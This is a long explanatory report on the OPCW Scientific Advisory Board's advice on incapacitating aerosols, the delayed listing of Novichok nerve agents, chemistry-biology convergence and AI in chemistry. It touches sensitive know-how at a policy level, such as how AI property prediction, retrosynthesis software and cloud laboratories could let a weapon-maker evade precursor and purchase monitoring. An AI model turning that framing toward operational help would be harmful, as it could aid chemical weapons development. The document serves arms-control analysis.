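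Members had discussed the issue for many years. In a statement that the OPCW published, Switzerland regretted that consensus did not seem possible and asked for a roll-call vote. The OPCW (2021) lists 52 sponsors of the decision, including the United States, Australia and Switzerland. It passed by 85 votes to 10, according to the US State Department statement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The State Department said that countries could no longer hide work on an offensive capability "under the guise" of law enforcement. France also voted in favour, but in its *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW* (2022) it encouraged members to keep discussing the issue.

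Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS two days later that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it was meant to ban. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other areas. The point about agriculture and pharmaceuticals is weak, because the decision concerns only aerosols for law enforcement and the members stated that it does not address other permitted purposes. But Shulgin was right that it contains no list. The Conference added no compound to the schedules, so the decision does not require companies to declare any of these chemicals or give routine inspectors new ones to look for.

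The lack of a list also has advantages. Many of these chemicals are medicines, which fit badly into a system built to restrict substances with little peaceful use, and a list would have been out of date as soon as somebody developed a new variant. But without a list, the prohibition depends on a government or investigator noticing that somebody has made or used such an aerosol.

When the board returned to the subject in 2023, it still knew of no CNS-acting chemical safe enough for police use, and it judged some to be as lethal as nerve agents. It also found that the decision's term "aerosolised" refers only to fine particles or droplets, so the Conference would have to revise the text to cover every airborne form. The board urged governments to share technical information on chemicals of concern. It also recommended that the Director-General consider setting up a temporary working group on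 CNS-acting chemicals, with members from bodies such as the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs.

Director-General Fernando Arias does not appear to have set up this group. In his reply to the 2023 report, he agreed that the board should stay vigilant about these chemicals but did not mention the group. The two groups he created afterwards dealt with chemical forensics and AI. In May 2024 the board listed CNS-acting chemicals as a topic that should "continue to be considered" for a future group. In April 2025 it asked instead for a workshop, which would involve a few days of presentations rather than the long study it had first proposed. Arias supported this request.

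### What the review conferences did with the reports

At each of the first three review conferences, in 2003, 2008 and 2013, all the members present agreed on a final report. Like the board, the conferences were cautious about the schedules. The 2003 conference affirmed that the ban is comprehensive, as the Director-General had suggested, and referred the salts dispute to the Council.

The 2018 conference received a bolder report from the board but could not agree on a final document. According to CBW Events, a project that chronicles chemical and biological weapons issues, the main disagreement was over who should say which side had used chemical weapons. At a special session that June, members had given the OPCW the power to identify those responsible where the evidence allowed. They could adopt the measure only by a vote, which soured relations before the review conference in November.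 Governments therefore gave no collective answer to the board's suggestion of a review of the schedules, though the dispute had little to do with chemistry. The 2023 conference also ended without an agreed final report.

How much this matters is debatable. The Director-General does not need a final report to create a working group, and the yearly Conference can make its own decisions. It approved the new Schedule 1 entries in 2019, a year after the first review conference to fail, and the understanding on CNS-acting chemicals in 2021. Both began as proposals that particular governments were willing to push. A final report is more useful for advice that no government is pushing, because a review conference can use it to refer an unresolved question to the Council, as the 2003 conference did with salts. No review conference has agreed on such a referral since 2013.

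## Why were the Novichok nerve agents listed only after they had been used?

No government proposed adding a nerve agent to the schedules until October 2018, more than 21 years after the Convention entered into force. By then somebody had used an unlisted one in Salisbury, England, and a woman in nearby Amesbury had died. The agent was one of the Novichoks (from the Russian for "newcomer"), a class that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. Experts outside the OPCW had discussed such agents for many years, and the board had looked at them in 2011. The procedure for changing the schedules accounts for less than two years of the delay.

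### The procedure for changing a schedule

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments two ways to alter the treaty. An ordinary amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members at a special conference, with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Administrative and technical changes to the annexes follow an easier procedure, as do all changes to the Annex on Chemicals.

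A change to the schedules starts when a member state sends the Director-General the proposed text and the information needed to assess it. The Director-General circulates the proposal and has 60 days from receiving it to assess how it would affect the treaty and the people who carry it out. The Executive Council must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of the same date.

All members then have 90 days to object to the Council's recommendation to adopt or reject the proposal. If none objects, the recommendation stands. If any member objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. The Conference treats the decision as a matter of substance, so it seeks consensus first and can otherwise decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A single member can therefore delay a change but cannot veto it. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the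 Director-General notifies the members, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

If nobody objects and every step uses its full time, the process takes 360 days: up to 90 for the Director-General and the Council to do their work, 90 for objections, and usually 180 before the change takes effect. If the Director-General and the Council finished at once, the total would fall to 270 days, and the Council could shorten it further by recommending an earlier effective date. The 90 days for objections are fixed. Realistically, the process takes at least about a year, and an objection adds the wait for the next yearly Conference.

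Article XV does not mention the board. The board's terms of reference let it advise on a proposal, but a proposal can go from submission to entry into force without the board seeing it.

### What the board said before anyone was poisoned

In the report that the OPCW published in April 2003, the board first raised a specific case, a family of nerve agents that the negotiators had not considered when they drew up the schedules. The board wrote that, from a scientific point of view, Schedule 1 would be the right place for this family and similar compounds "alluded to in the literature" if governments decided to list them. It cited an article in a specialist newsletter as its source. The board did not use the name Novichok, so its statement is best read as a warning about new nerve agents in general.

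The board had no access to intelligence, so it could say only that other new agents might exist, including some that belonged in Schedule 1. The Director-General at the time was more definite about the unlisted agents, writing in the covering note, "Such chemicals, however, do exist."

In 2008 Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, published a book that described the Novichoks as a new class of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had investigated. The board discussed the agents in April 2011. In its report, which the OPCW published in October 2012, the board wrote that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" for a technical assessment, and it declined to comment further. Mirzayanov had reported that the compounds were highly toxic, and they had no recorded industrial use, but no peer-reviewed work had confirmed their existence or properties. The board's chair, Stefan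 Mogl, repeated its position in remarks that the OPCW circulated in March 2013, but he named the Novichoks as an example of unlisted chemicals that might pose a risk to the Convention.

The board seems to have been stricter in 2012 than in 2003. In 2003 it was willing to say where a family of agents would belong in the schedules, based on chemistry published in a newsletter, but in 2012 it would not do so, even conditionally, for a class that Mirzayanov, a former insider, had described in a book. One difference may be that the book also alleged a secret weapons programme, so assessing it would have meant judging a member state's past. Because the board works by consensus, any board member who objected to that could have stopped it from commenting.

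### Salisbury, Amesbury and a two-month review

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy and double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help, and the OPCW's analysis confirmed the identity of a toxic chemical that was not in any schedule.

A second exposure followed on 30 June in Amesbury. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that two residents, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, had found a discarded perfume bottle. Sturgess sprayed some of the contents on both wrists, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later. Rowley survived. *Arms Control Today* reported that the United States and many other governments accused Russian military intelligence of the Salisbury attack. Russia denied involvement.

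The Director-General's request to the board, dated 30 April, came between the two poisonings. The OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018) made it public two days later. The Director-General wrote that the Salisbury agent's structure had appeared in open literature, but that no state had ever declared the agent and no peer-reviewed publication contained information about it. Chemistry magazines and journals were by then speculating about the agent, and governments would need "a clear, factual basis" for deciding what to do.

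The request set nine tasks. The board was to list the chemicals that people had suggested as new nerve agents of this kind and find out whether anyone had reported making them. It was to summarise what was credibly known about their properties, detection and medical treatment, look for legitimate uses, check whether any were covered by an existing schedule or included in the OPCW Central Analytical Database, and identify what remained unknown. The Director-General gave governments until the end of May to send in anything useful. Twelve board members volunteered to do the work by correspondence, according to *Briefing to States Parties* (Tang and Curty, 2019), which the board's then chair and vice-chair gave a year later.

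The board's reply is dated 3 July 2018, three days after the Amesbury exposure. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) summarizes it. The members started with the chemicals they had discussed in 2011, searched papers and patents, and identified a set of relevant families. They found almost no technical information, especially about toxicity, and no experimental data for some of the chemicals in those families. They also found no established peaceful use.

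Most of the recommendations concerned readiness. The board wanted inspectors to be able to detect the agents in the field, protect themselves and get treatment if exposed. It asked for safe procedures for handling samples, and for reference standards and measurements for laboratories to compare their findings with. None of the information needed for this was in the open literature, so the board urged governments to share what they had while keeping the risk of proliferation low. It also recommended considering whether to add new nerve agents and their precursors to the schedules.

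That last recommendation went well beyond what the board had said in 2012. The published evidence had hardly improved since then, but someone had used such an agent and the OPCW had confirmed what it was.

### Two proposals and a year of argument

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018 to add two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia submitted its own proposals, covering five groups of chemicals, on 29 November. Russia said the United States had developed the chemicals Russia was proposing, according to AFP's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first* (2019). So each side was asking the OPCW to list agents it associated with the other.

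The Council took up the joint proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed, and recommended that members adopt it. The Canadian ambassador, Sabine Nölke, argued that listing would strengthen the treaty by bringing the agents under declaration and verification. Russia did not block the decision but refused to associate itself with it, according to TASS's *Russia refuses to associate itself with OPCW's decision on Novichok agents*. The Russian mission called the proposal politically motivated. But Shulgin (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, told the same meeting that Russia was "an initiator" of the work to extend the schedules, and traced its part in that work to May 2018 and the Director-General's request to the board.

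The Council considered Russia's package of proposals on 25 February but did not recommend it. According to the OPCW, members could not agree that the fifth group, a set of 14 individual chemicals, met the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1.

On 9 April, Russia objected to the Council's decision on the joint proposal, made 85 days earlier, and Burundi objected to the outcome on the Russian proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November on an equal footing. Without the objections, the joint proposal would have gone through by itself in mid-April and the Russian one would have failed.

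Several states, including Syria, then suggested that the board review both texts and develop a compromise. The suggestion failed because Article XV allows only member states to make proposals. The board's 25 scientists would have been reasonably well placed to say which chemicals fitted the guidelines, but the job went to diplomats, many of whom struggled with the chemistry. The Secretariat held briefings to explain the chemical names in the two texts, and found that drawings of the molecules worked better than the names. The board suggested that the OPCW consider adding such drawings to the annex.

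The four governments negotiated over the summer, with the Secretariat taking part. On 24 September Russia submitted a modified proposal that took account of the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's discussion. CBW Events (2019) noted that Russia had changed its position on the fifth group and that the United States and Britain had responded warmly. The final text includes the other four groups but not the set of 14.

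The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes a bargain in which Russia dropped its resistance to the joint proposal after the others had accepted the Russian one. Director-General Fernando Arias said that this was the first time members had updated the annex.

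The wording of the two decisions probably made the compromise easier. In the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which contains the joint proposal, the members recalled the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury and the loss of life but blamed nobody. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which contains the Russian proposal, mentions neither town.

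The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) merges the two decisions into four new entries, 1.A.13 to 1.A.16, and gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect.

| Step | Time limit in Article XV | Joint proposal | Russian proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
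| Council's decision | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: not recommended |
| Objection | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, in modified form |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

### How long it took

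The joint proposal entered into force 600 days after its submission. Without Russia's objection, it could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, about eight months earlier. But the objection led to a result that Russia accepted, which may matter more than the delay if the aim is for every member to apply the new entries.

Nobody proposed listing the agents until more than seven months after the Salisbury attack. The Conference decided to add them almost 21 months after the attack, and the new entries came into force 27 months after it.

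The wait is much longer when measured from the board's work. The new entries took effect a little over 17 years after the board's 2003 report. That report did not name the Novichoks, so the board's discussion in April 2011 may be a fairer starting point, which makes the wait just over nine years. On either count, most of the time passed before October 2018, while the OPCW had no proposal to process. Even if the procedure had been twice as fast, the agents would still have been unlisted on the day of the attack.

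### Why nobody moved earlier

The board stayed silent partly because it required published evidence. Peer review is a sensible standard for most of the board's work, but it suits secret weapons badly, because the people who make them do not publish and others have little reason to study them. The board could have avoided this problem in 2012 by saying that the agents belonged in Schedule 1 if they were as Mirzayanov described them. I doubt that this would have changed much, because the board had said something very similar in 2003 and no government took it up.

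Governments did not depend on the board for their information. In July 2018 the board reported that there was almost no technical data on the agents. Just over three months later, three governments submitted a legal text defining two whole families of them. British health authorities had issued guidance for emergency departments that July, and the US health department published its own on "fourth generation agents" in January 2019. Some of this information could have come from the Salisbury samples and Mirzayanov's book, but it is hard to believe that all of it did. In 2019 the board noticed that some new papers contradicted what was known about the Salisbury agent, which implies that somebody had better data than those papers contained.

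States that know about a secret chemical weapon have reasons not to propose adding it to the schedules. A state that developed the weapon and never declared it would draw attention to that history, while one that learned of it through espionage would reveal what its spies had found. Neither motive appears in the OPCW's documents, though states would be unlikely to disclose either one there.

In 2003 the then Director-General publicly gave one reason, the fear of spreading knowledge. The worry is serious because a schedule entry has to be precise enough for companies and customs officers to apply. Unlike a rumour in a newsletter, it also shows every reader that governments take those particular chemicals seriously as weapons.

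However, the argument weakened over time. Mirzayanov published descriptions of the agents in a book in 2008, and scientific magazines around the world discussed them in 2018. The argument also never justified withholding information from the OPCW. If governments had sent their data in confidence, as the board asked in 2003, the board would have had much less reason to complain in 2018 that it could find nothing.

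The remaining explanation is political will. Any member of the Convention could have proposed listing the agents in any year. The usual objection to longer lists, that they create paperwork for industry, barely applied because the Secretariat judged that none of the proposed chemicals had industrial or commercial uses and expected little effect on declarations. Before 2018, a proposer could expect a quarrel with Russia, awkward questions about sources and only a modest practical gain, since the general purpose criterion already banned the agents as weapons. After the Salisbury attack, the quarrel had already begun, the OPCW had confirmed the agent's identity, and a proposal offered a way to respond.

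Secrecy and the lack of a political reason to act seem to me the main causes, and they reinforced each other. The governments that knew the most about the agents also had the most to lose by speaking first, and the others had no reliable information to put in a proposal. The board's caution made the delay easier to accept but did not cause it.

An earlier listing is also unlikely to have prevented the attack. Whoever carried it out was already breaking an absolute ban, and routine inspections cover only declared sites. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calls the 2019 change "a technical fix", which is fair because it did not identify a culprit or uncover a stockpile. An earlier listing might have made more difference to the response. Laboratories would have had grounds to prepare reference data, and doctors might have had guidance before the first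 patients arrived.

### The missing data

Listing the agents did not supply the information that the board had asked for. Together, the decisions name eight individual chemicals, six of which had no Chemical Abstracts Service number, which suggests how little information there was. All eight had a number by the time the OPCW issued the consolidated text on 23 December 2019, but a catalogue number does not help an inspector analyse a sample or a doctor treat a patient.

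Some researchers tried to fill the gap with calculations. In June 2019 a board member, Ponnadurai Ramasami, presented a computer study of how the new agents behave and break down. Board members pointed to doubts about the validity of several published studies of this kind, and recommended that researchers first test their methods on older nerve agents, where they can check the results against experiments. Only laboratories that have the new agents can do such experiments on them, and most of those laboratories work for governments.

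In 2023, nearly five years after first appealing for it, the board complained that it lacked basic information on the newly scheduled chemicals. In 2025, it was proposing a workshop to collect the same information.

Some governments may have given the OPCW confidential measurements for the new entries, which public documents would not show. But the board's members are bound by secrecy agreements, so they could be told of such data, and they were still asking for it in April 2025. No document published by early December 2026 shows that the gap has narrowed or that the workshop has taken place.

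## What did the board find as chemistry and biology merged?

The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in the late 1980s were thinking mainly of factories like those where armies had made nerve and blister agents. Companies already used living organisms to make some chemicals, but rarely in large amounts. Since then, chemists and biologists have begun to do some of each other's work, a trend the board calls convergence.

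Chemistry and biology are merging in two directions. In one, living organisms, or the enzymes that speed up reactions inside them, make chemicals that factories used to make from oil. Brewers have long used yeast to turn sugar into alcohol. According to the OPCW's 2012 report, manufacturers were by then using biological processes to make lactic acid and 1,3-propanediol, an ingredient of some plastics, at a scale of more than 45,000 tonnes a year. Researchers had also engineered microbes to make artemisinic acid, the starting material for a malaria drug, which companies otherwise had to extract from scarce plants.

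In the other direction, chemists now make things that only living organisms used to make. They build the small proteins used in some medicines and assemble DNA from its four chemical units. By 2012 they had assembled a bacterial genome more than a million units long.

The ban applies however a toxic chemical is made, so neither direction puts a weapon outside it. The OPCW made this point in *A Convergent Convention?* (2017) to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the separate treaty that bans germ weapons and toxins. The board had to work out whether convergence made any weapon easier to produce, and whether declarations and inspections still covered the right plants.

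### The working group of 2011 to 2013

In 2008 the Director-General told governments that convergence clearly affected the Convention's scientific basis, but that it was less clear how they should change their implementation of the treaty. In 2011 the board asked for a temporary working group because it wanted help from people who knew the biotechnology industry. The group's final report is the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014).

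The report lists 14 members of the group, including scientists from military research institutes in Australia, Britain, China and Russia, a United Nations official, and a researcher from the chemical company DuPont. William Kane, a consultant to Monsanto, chaired the group after its first meeting. He and the DuPont researcher gave the group industrial experience, which the board itself lacked in April 2025. The group's guest speakers included a scientist from a biotechnology company and a member of a Dutch group of amateur biologists. *On the Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (Mogl, 2013) presented the working group's early findings to biological weapons experts in August 2013, before the last of its four meetings.

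The group's first chair, Robert Mathews of Australia's defence science organisation, told members that most articles on the subject dealt with what was theoretically possible, and few with what anyone could realistically achieve. The Director-General asked the group to find out how far industry had adopted biological production, whether anyone could use it to make toxic chemicals, and whether chemists could make toxins and other substances of biological origin. The group also had to say what "produced by synthesis" means in the Convention, look for benefits as well as risks, and suggest early signs of a breakthrough that would matter to the treaty.

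The group expected biological processes to account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by 2020, a figure it took from a trade magazine. In the OPCW's 2018 report, the board wrote that adoption had fallen short of predictions for bulk and fine chemicals, partly because cheap oil had kept the older processes competitive. Companies had instead adopted biological production for specialty products such as flavours and fragrances. The board had never based its advice on the 10 per cent figure alone, but the missed forecast shows how much the pace of convergence depends on factors such as the oil price, which a panel of chemists has no special skill in forecasting.

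Many of the group's findings were good news for the OPCW. Biologists had engineered enzymes that break down nerve agents, including one that worked 15,000 times better than its natural form. Such enzymes might clean contaminated equipment with less damage than harsh chemicals do. Researchers were also testing a human enzyme, produced in the milk of genetically modified goats, as a treatment for nerve agent poisoning. No such protein drug had approval for human use at the time.

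### Could organisms make chemical weapons?

In 2012, before the group had finished its work, the board provisionally concluded that biological production offered "no apparent advantage" for the nerve and blister agents in Schedule 1. The group agreed in 2014, finding that scheduled chemicals would be harder to make as weapons with biology than with ordinary chemistry. It also thought organisms were more likely to produce a precursor than a finished agent, because the agent might kill the organism.

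The board kept this judgement in 2018. It knew of no case of anyone making such an agent or its precursors biologically. It also noted that although fermentation plants differ from chemical plants in equipment and size, any plant handling highly toxic substances would need containment and safety measures that inspectors would recognise. The board neither repeated nor withdrew the judgement in the sections on biotechnology and biological production in the OPCW's 2023 report.

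In 2014 the group thought that engineering organisms to produce toxins was at least conceivable but offered little practical gain at the time. It rated the threat from making toxins chemically as low. It was also not very worried about bioregulators, which control such things as blood pressure, sleep and mood. Some outside experts feared that a state could turn them into new incapacitating weapons. The group replied that peptides, the short chains of amino acids that make up the largest class of bioregulators, break down quickly in the body, are poorly absorbed and cost a lot to make. It wrote that the danger "may have been somewhat overstated". In 2018 the board repeated most of this and added that the belief that new genetic tools remove the need for skill was partly mistaken, because the tools demand different skills.

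Five years later, in its 2023 report, the board sounded much more worried. It wrote that biotechnology had made toxins "much more accessible", that technical barriers were "falling quickly", and that amateur groups and student competitions had made professional knowledge easy to find. It saw a growing risk of a new toxin or bioregulator that existing detectors and treatments would not work against. It named genome editing, cheaper commercial DNA and AI among the causes.

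Some of these tools had improved a great deal since 2018, so a change of view is not surprising. But the board had discussed student competitions as early as 2014 without drawing such a conclusion, and in 2023 it did not explain why its view of the skill needed had changed. The public version has no references, so the change is hard to check.

The board then made a mild recommendation, advising the OPCW to "continue to investigate" how synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new purposes, might affect verification. In its analysis, the board also called for an international system of governance to prevent misuse of these technologies, but left this out of its numbered recommendations, the part diplomats are most likely to read.

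### Between two treaties

Toxins and bioregulators are chemicals of biological origin, so both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention forbid their use as weapons. But the board warned in 2012 that they "risk falling between the two conventions".

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention concentrate on scheduled chemicals during routine visits, and the schedules include only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, and no bioregulators. The declaration thresholds for unscheduled chemicals are set in tonnes, a poor measure for substances that are active in tiny amounts. Each treaty also has its own diplomats and experts, and each group can reasonably assume that the other is dealing with toxins and bioregulators.

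The working group called for more contact between the two groups of experts. It recommended that the board and the Secretariat keep attending biological weapons meetings, and that the Director-General meet the chair of those meetings and consider biologists for seats on the board. The Director-General at the time, Ahmet Üzümcü, accepted these ideas in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-First Session* (2014), and Kane presented the group's findings to biological weapons experts that August. The board has had no permanent counterpart because members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were still developing a way to review science when the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) appeared.

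Contact between experts does help. It cannot give the Biological Weapons Convention inspectors, though, or put a bioregulator on a schedule.

### "Produced by synthesis"

A plant must declare itself if it makes more than a certain amount of unlisted organic chemicals "by synthesis". In the longest argument over convergence, members disagree over whether making chemicals with microbes in a tank counts as synthesis.

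In the OPCW's *Meaning of "Production" as Defined in Article II, Subparagraph 12(a)* (1997), the Conference of the States Parties decided that "production" of scheduled chemicals includes biological processes. A company that used microbes to make a scheduled chemical would therefore face the same rules as one that used a chemical reactor. The decision did not extend to unscheduled chemicals.

The board advised in 1999 that biological processes should count as "synthesis" for unlisted chemicals too. The advice had little practical effect then, because hardly any company used biology to make them in declarable amounts. By 2012 that had changed, and the board repeated its view that "synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. The convergence group and the working group on verification took the same position, as did the board in its 2018 report.

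Taken literally, this would cover a great many plants. The main threshold is 200 tonnes a year, and a factory making 45,000 tonnes of lactic acid exceeds it more than 200 times. An ordinary-sized brewery could also exceed it, since about five million litres of beer at 5 per cent alcohol contain 200 tonnes of ethanol. The convergence group therefore suggested counting every biological process and then exempting plants that aren't relevant to the treaty, such as those making alcoholic drinks or biofuels.

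Governments did not take up the suggestion. Üzümcü's 2014 reply put off any policy proposals until the verification group had finished, which it did in June 2015. The Secretariat then surveyed members on how they handled such plants (OPCW, *Survey on Biomediated Processes*, 2016). The OPCW (2017) reported that 17 states did not declare all of them. Some took "synthesis" to mean only traditional chemistry. Others had national rules or guidance that left out biological processes, and some exempted plants whose products people eat or drink. One respondent counted certain peptides, but not proteins, as the relevant kind of chemical.

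Several of these exemptions resemble what the working group had in mind, but each government chose its own, so identical factories in neighbouring countries can have different duties. The OPCW also cannot tell from a country's declarations whether the country has few fermentation plants or does not report them.

The narrow reading has a respectable case. Under the board's reading, companies would have to file more paperwork, and the OPCW would not gain many inspections. The treaty caps the number of random visits to any one country, so adding hundreds of fermentation plants in a large economy would mostly reduce the chance of a visit to each chemical plant already on the list. The board's reading makes sense only with exemptions or a selection method that favours the plants that matter most, and governments would have to agree on those as well.

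In 2018 the board encouraged members to keep discussing what "produced by synthesis" means. The phrase does not appear in its 2023 recommendations, and governments do not appear to have settled the question.

### Learning to identify toxins

Laboratories have made more progress, though from a low base. Identifying a toxin poses problems that do not arise with a nerve agent. A protein toxin remains active after the organism that made it has gone, but a DNA test will not find it because it contains no genetic material. Laboratories also have to tell a toxin's variants apart without missing any dangerous ones.

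The two toxins in Schedule 1, ricin and saxitoxin, require different methods of identification. A ricin molecule is more than 200 times as heavy as a saxitoxin molecule. Chemists can identify saxitoxin with much the same instruments they use for other small molecules. They also need biochemical tests to identify ricin, such as tests with antibodies that bind to the protein, and few laboratories are good at both kinds of analysis.

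By 2012 the board had recommended methods for analysing the two toxins and criteria for deciding when a laboratory had identified one. It issued fact sheets on both toxins in February 2014. By 2018 the OPCW had started exercises in which laboratories analyse toxin samples and compare methods. The board welcomed the exercises but listed what was still missing, including certified reference materials, common procedures and regular proficiency tests. The OPCW uses proficiency tests to decide which laboratories may analyse samples from real investigations.

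The Director-General created a temporary working group on the analysis of biotoxins in 2021. The group delivered its final report in April 2023, weeks before that year's review conference and two months after the board's report, so the board had to rely on the group's first six meetings. By then the group had found that no single technique works for all toxins. It advised the OPCW's designated laboratories to keep improving their work on ricin and saxitoxin. For unlisted toxins, the board wanted the OPCW to draw on outside laboratories, including those on the UN Secretary-General's list for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks. This would avoid building a second set of specialists from scratch and bring together laboratories that serve the two treaties.

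The board also proposed a permanent working group with the UN network to agree on techniques and reporting standards, and asked the OPCW to turn its exercises into a proper proficiency test. The OPCW therefore still had no regular test of whether laboratories could apply the methods the board had recommended for the two listed toxins more than ten years earlier.

### What became of the advice

The convergence group made 19 recommendations. Üzümcü agreed with its report and published a table showing what the OPCW would do about each one. For the first 11, which cover production technology, toxins, bioregulators, protective equipment and similar subjects, the main action was regular monitoring by the board and the Secretariat. The table also listed a possible new working group in 2016 or 2017. The convergence group had suggested that it be revived about every five years, before each of the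 board's big reports, but no second group on convergence has been set up.

Workshops took over part of its role. One series, Spiez CONVERGENCE, was named after Spiez Laboratory, where Mogl worked, and board members attended its meetings in 2014, 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2022. According to the board's 2018 report, participants in the first two noted that chemistry was merging with computing, engineering and materials science as well as biology, and that progress in one field often depended on tools from another, such as robotics or methods for handling large databases. The board listed the three later workshops among its sources in 2023, but its biotechnology section does not attribute any finding to them. A series of short meetings can bring new developments to light earlier than a report written every five years, but this one has no mandate from the Director-General, and nobody at the OPCW has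 to reply to its findings.

Governments have not added any toxins or bioregulators to the schedules because of this work. For bioregulators, that is consistent with the board's advice, because the board rated the threat as low in both 2014 and 2018, and monitoring is a sensible response to a low threat. The board's more pessimistic assessment in 2023 would justify another look. The schedule review that the board suggested in 2018 would have included both toxins and bioregulators.

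On the inspection rules, by contrast, the board asked for a specific change and gave the same advice for almost 20 years. But it did not supply evidence on whether a biological production plant could be converted to make chemicals of concern, which might have influenced the argument. States that leave such plants out of their declarations do little harm if conversion is impractical, but if it is feasible, they are leaving out plants that inspectors ought to see. In 2014 the working group asked the Secretariat to study the question. In his table, Üzümcü promised only that the Secretariat would "engage with the relevant entities", and in 2018 the board was still asking it to assess the possibility.

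## What has the board concluded about AI in chemistry?

In its 2012 report, the board noted that chemists were sharing more data and building larger databases of chemicals, especially biologically active ones. In 2026, a working group of the board concluded that AI was "already reshaping core areas of chemical science" that matter to the Convention. Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern how the OPCW could use AI in its own work, and none proposes changing the schedules.

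### From databases to a working group

The group traced the history of the subject in its report, which the OPCW published in March 2026. In 2017 the board discussed uses of AI at a workshop in Brazil on new technologies for chemical security. Its 2018 report to the review conference had a section on big data, informatics and AI, but recommended only that the board and the Secretariat keep assessing these fields. In June 2022 the board held a two-day workshop on AI in drug discovery, laboratory automation and the planning of chemical syntheses. Eight months later it advised the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely and to consider the opportunities as well as the risks.

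In both 2018 and 2023, the board's advice was essentially to keep watching AI. In April 2024 the then Director-General, Fernando Arias, brought ten outside experts to The Hague for two days to explain what AI could do. They included people from IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture, according to a statement by the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI and existential risks. In May the board heard briefings on machine learning and laboratory automation, as the OPCW (2024) recorded, and recommended a working group. Arias announced in July that he would create one.

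In October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the Convention, with 190 participants from 46 member states. They discussed the risks and how developing countries could share in the benefits, according to the OPCW (2025). The working group began on 1 January 2025.

In the group's mandate, Arias mentioned the attention that governments and international organisations were paying to AI, as well as the technology's novelty and speed. The group observed that many important advances come from outside chemistry, which is awkward for an organisation whose expertise is in chemical weapons. A board of chemists can follow a new reaction through the journals they already read, but they may not see why a new kind of language model matters until somebody applies it to molecules.

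### What the tools do

Making a chemical weapon has traditionally required particular chemicals, suitable equipment and people with the right skills. Each of these can reveal the project. For example, a supplier may wonder why a customer with no factory wants a certain chemical. The group examined several technologies that could make such signs less reliable.

One is property prediction. A program learns from chemicals that laboratories have measured, then estimates the properties of others, such as how easily they evaporate or how toxic they are. Drug companies use these estimates to discard molecules that would probably harm patients before anyone spends money making them. The group cited a 2018 study in which software reached an average accuracy of 87 per cent across nine kinds of toxicity test, while repeated animal tests gave the same result 81 per cent of the time. The software is least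 reliable where it has few measurements to learn from, so its average accuracy may not hold for an unusual chemical.

Property prediction matters to anyone looking for warning signs because it lets a person do part of the search for a toxic chemical on a computer. The person can compare many candidates without buying anything or running an experiment that a colleague might notice.

Synthesis planning programs help with the next task, working out how to make a molecule. They use rules learned from large collections of known reactions to work backwards from the finished product to simpler chemicals, a method called retrosynthesis. This saves chemists time and can suggest routes they would not have thought of. A government that watches for purchases of listed precursors can miss a weapon-maker who does not need them, and the group warned that planning software might find routes that avoid them.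 It also thought the software reduced the expertise that planning requires, although a proposed route can still fail in the laboratory.

Customers of cloud laboratories never handle the chemicals. They send instructions over the internet, and robots at the company's premises carry out the experiment and return the results. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, identified 15 organisations offering such services in 2025. Most customers are ordinary scientists who lack expensive equipment. But because the laboratory buys the chemicals and owns the machines, a customer's purchases reveal very little.

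In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each experiment based on the previous result, so a cycle of testing and improvement can run with little human help. A project that uses one may need fewer experienced chemists and less space. These laboratories are still mainly at advanced research centres, but the group noted that companies were starting to sell standard components for them.

The group was particularly interested in the effects of combining these tools. In principle, a user could design a complex molecule and have a distant laboratory make it without touching a chemical. Monitoring based on purchases might then give "only a partial picture". The group's chapter on these laboratories describes no case of anyone using one to make a weapon.

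Remote laboratories could also make some misuse easier to catch. The company that runs one can check who its customers are, refuse suspicious orders and record every experiment, so it can know more than most suppliers do about how their products are used. The group was cautious about this benefit because it depends on how each company designs and manages its service. According to a 2025 review the group cited, the security concerns are manageable if operators take precautions early, keep people clearly accountable and protect their systems from hackers.

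Chemistry that uses AI still involves chemicals at a physical site, and the Convention's rules apply to an automated laboratory just as they do to any other.

### A predicted molecule is not a weapon

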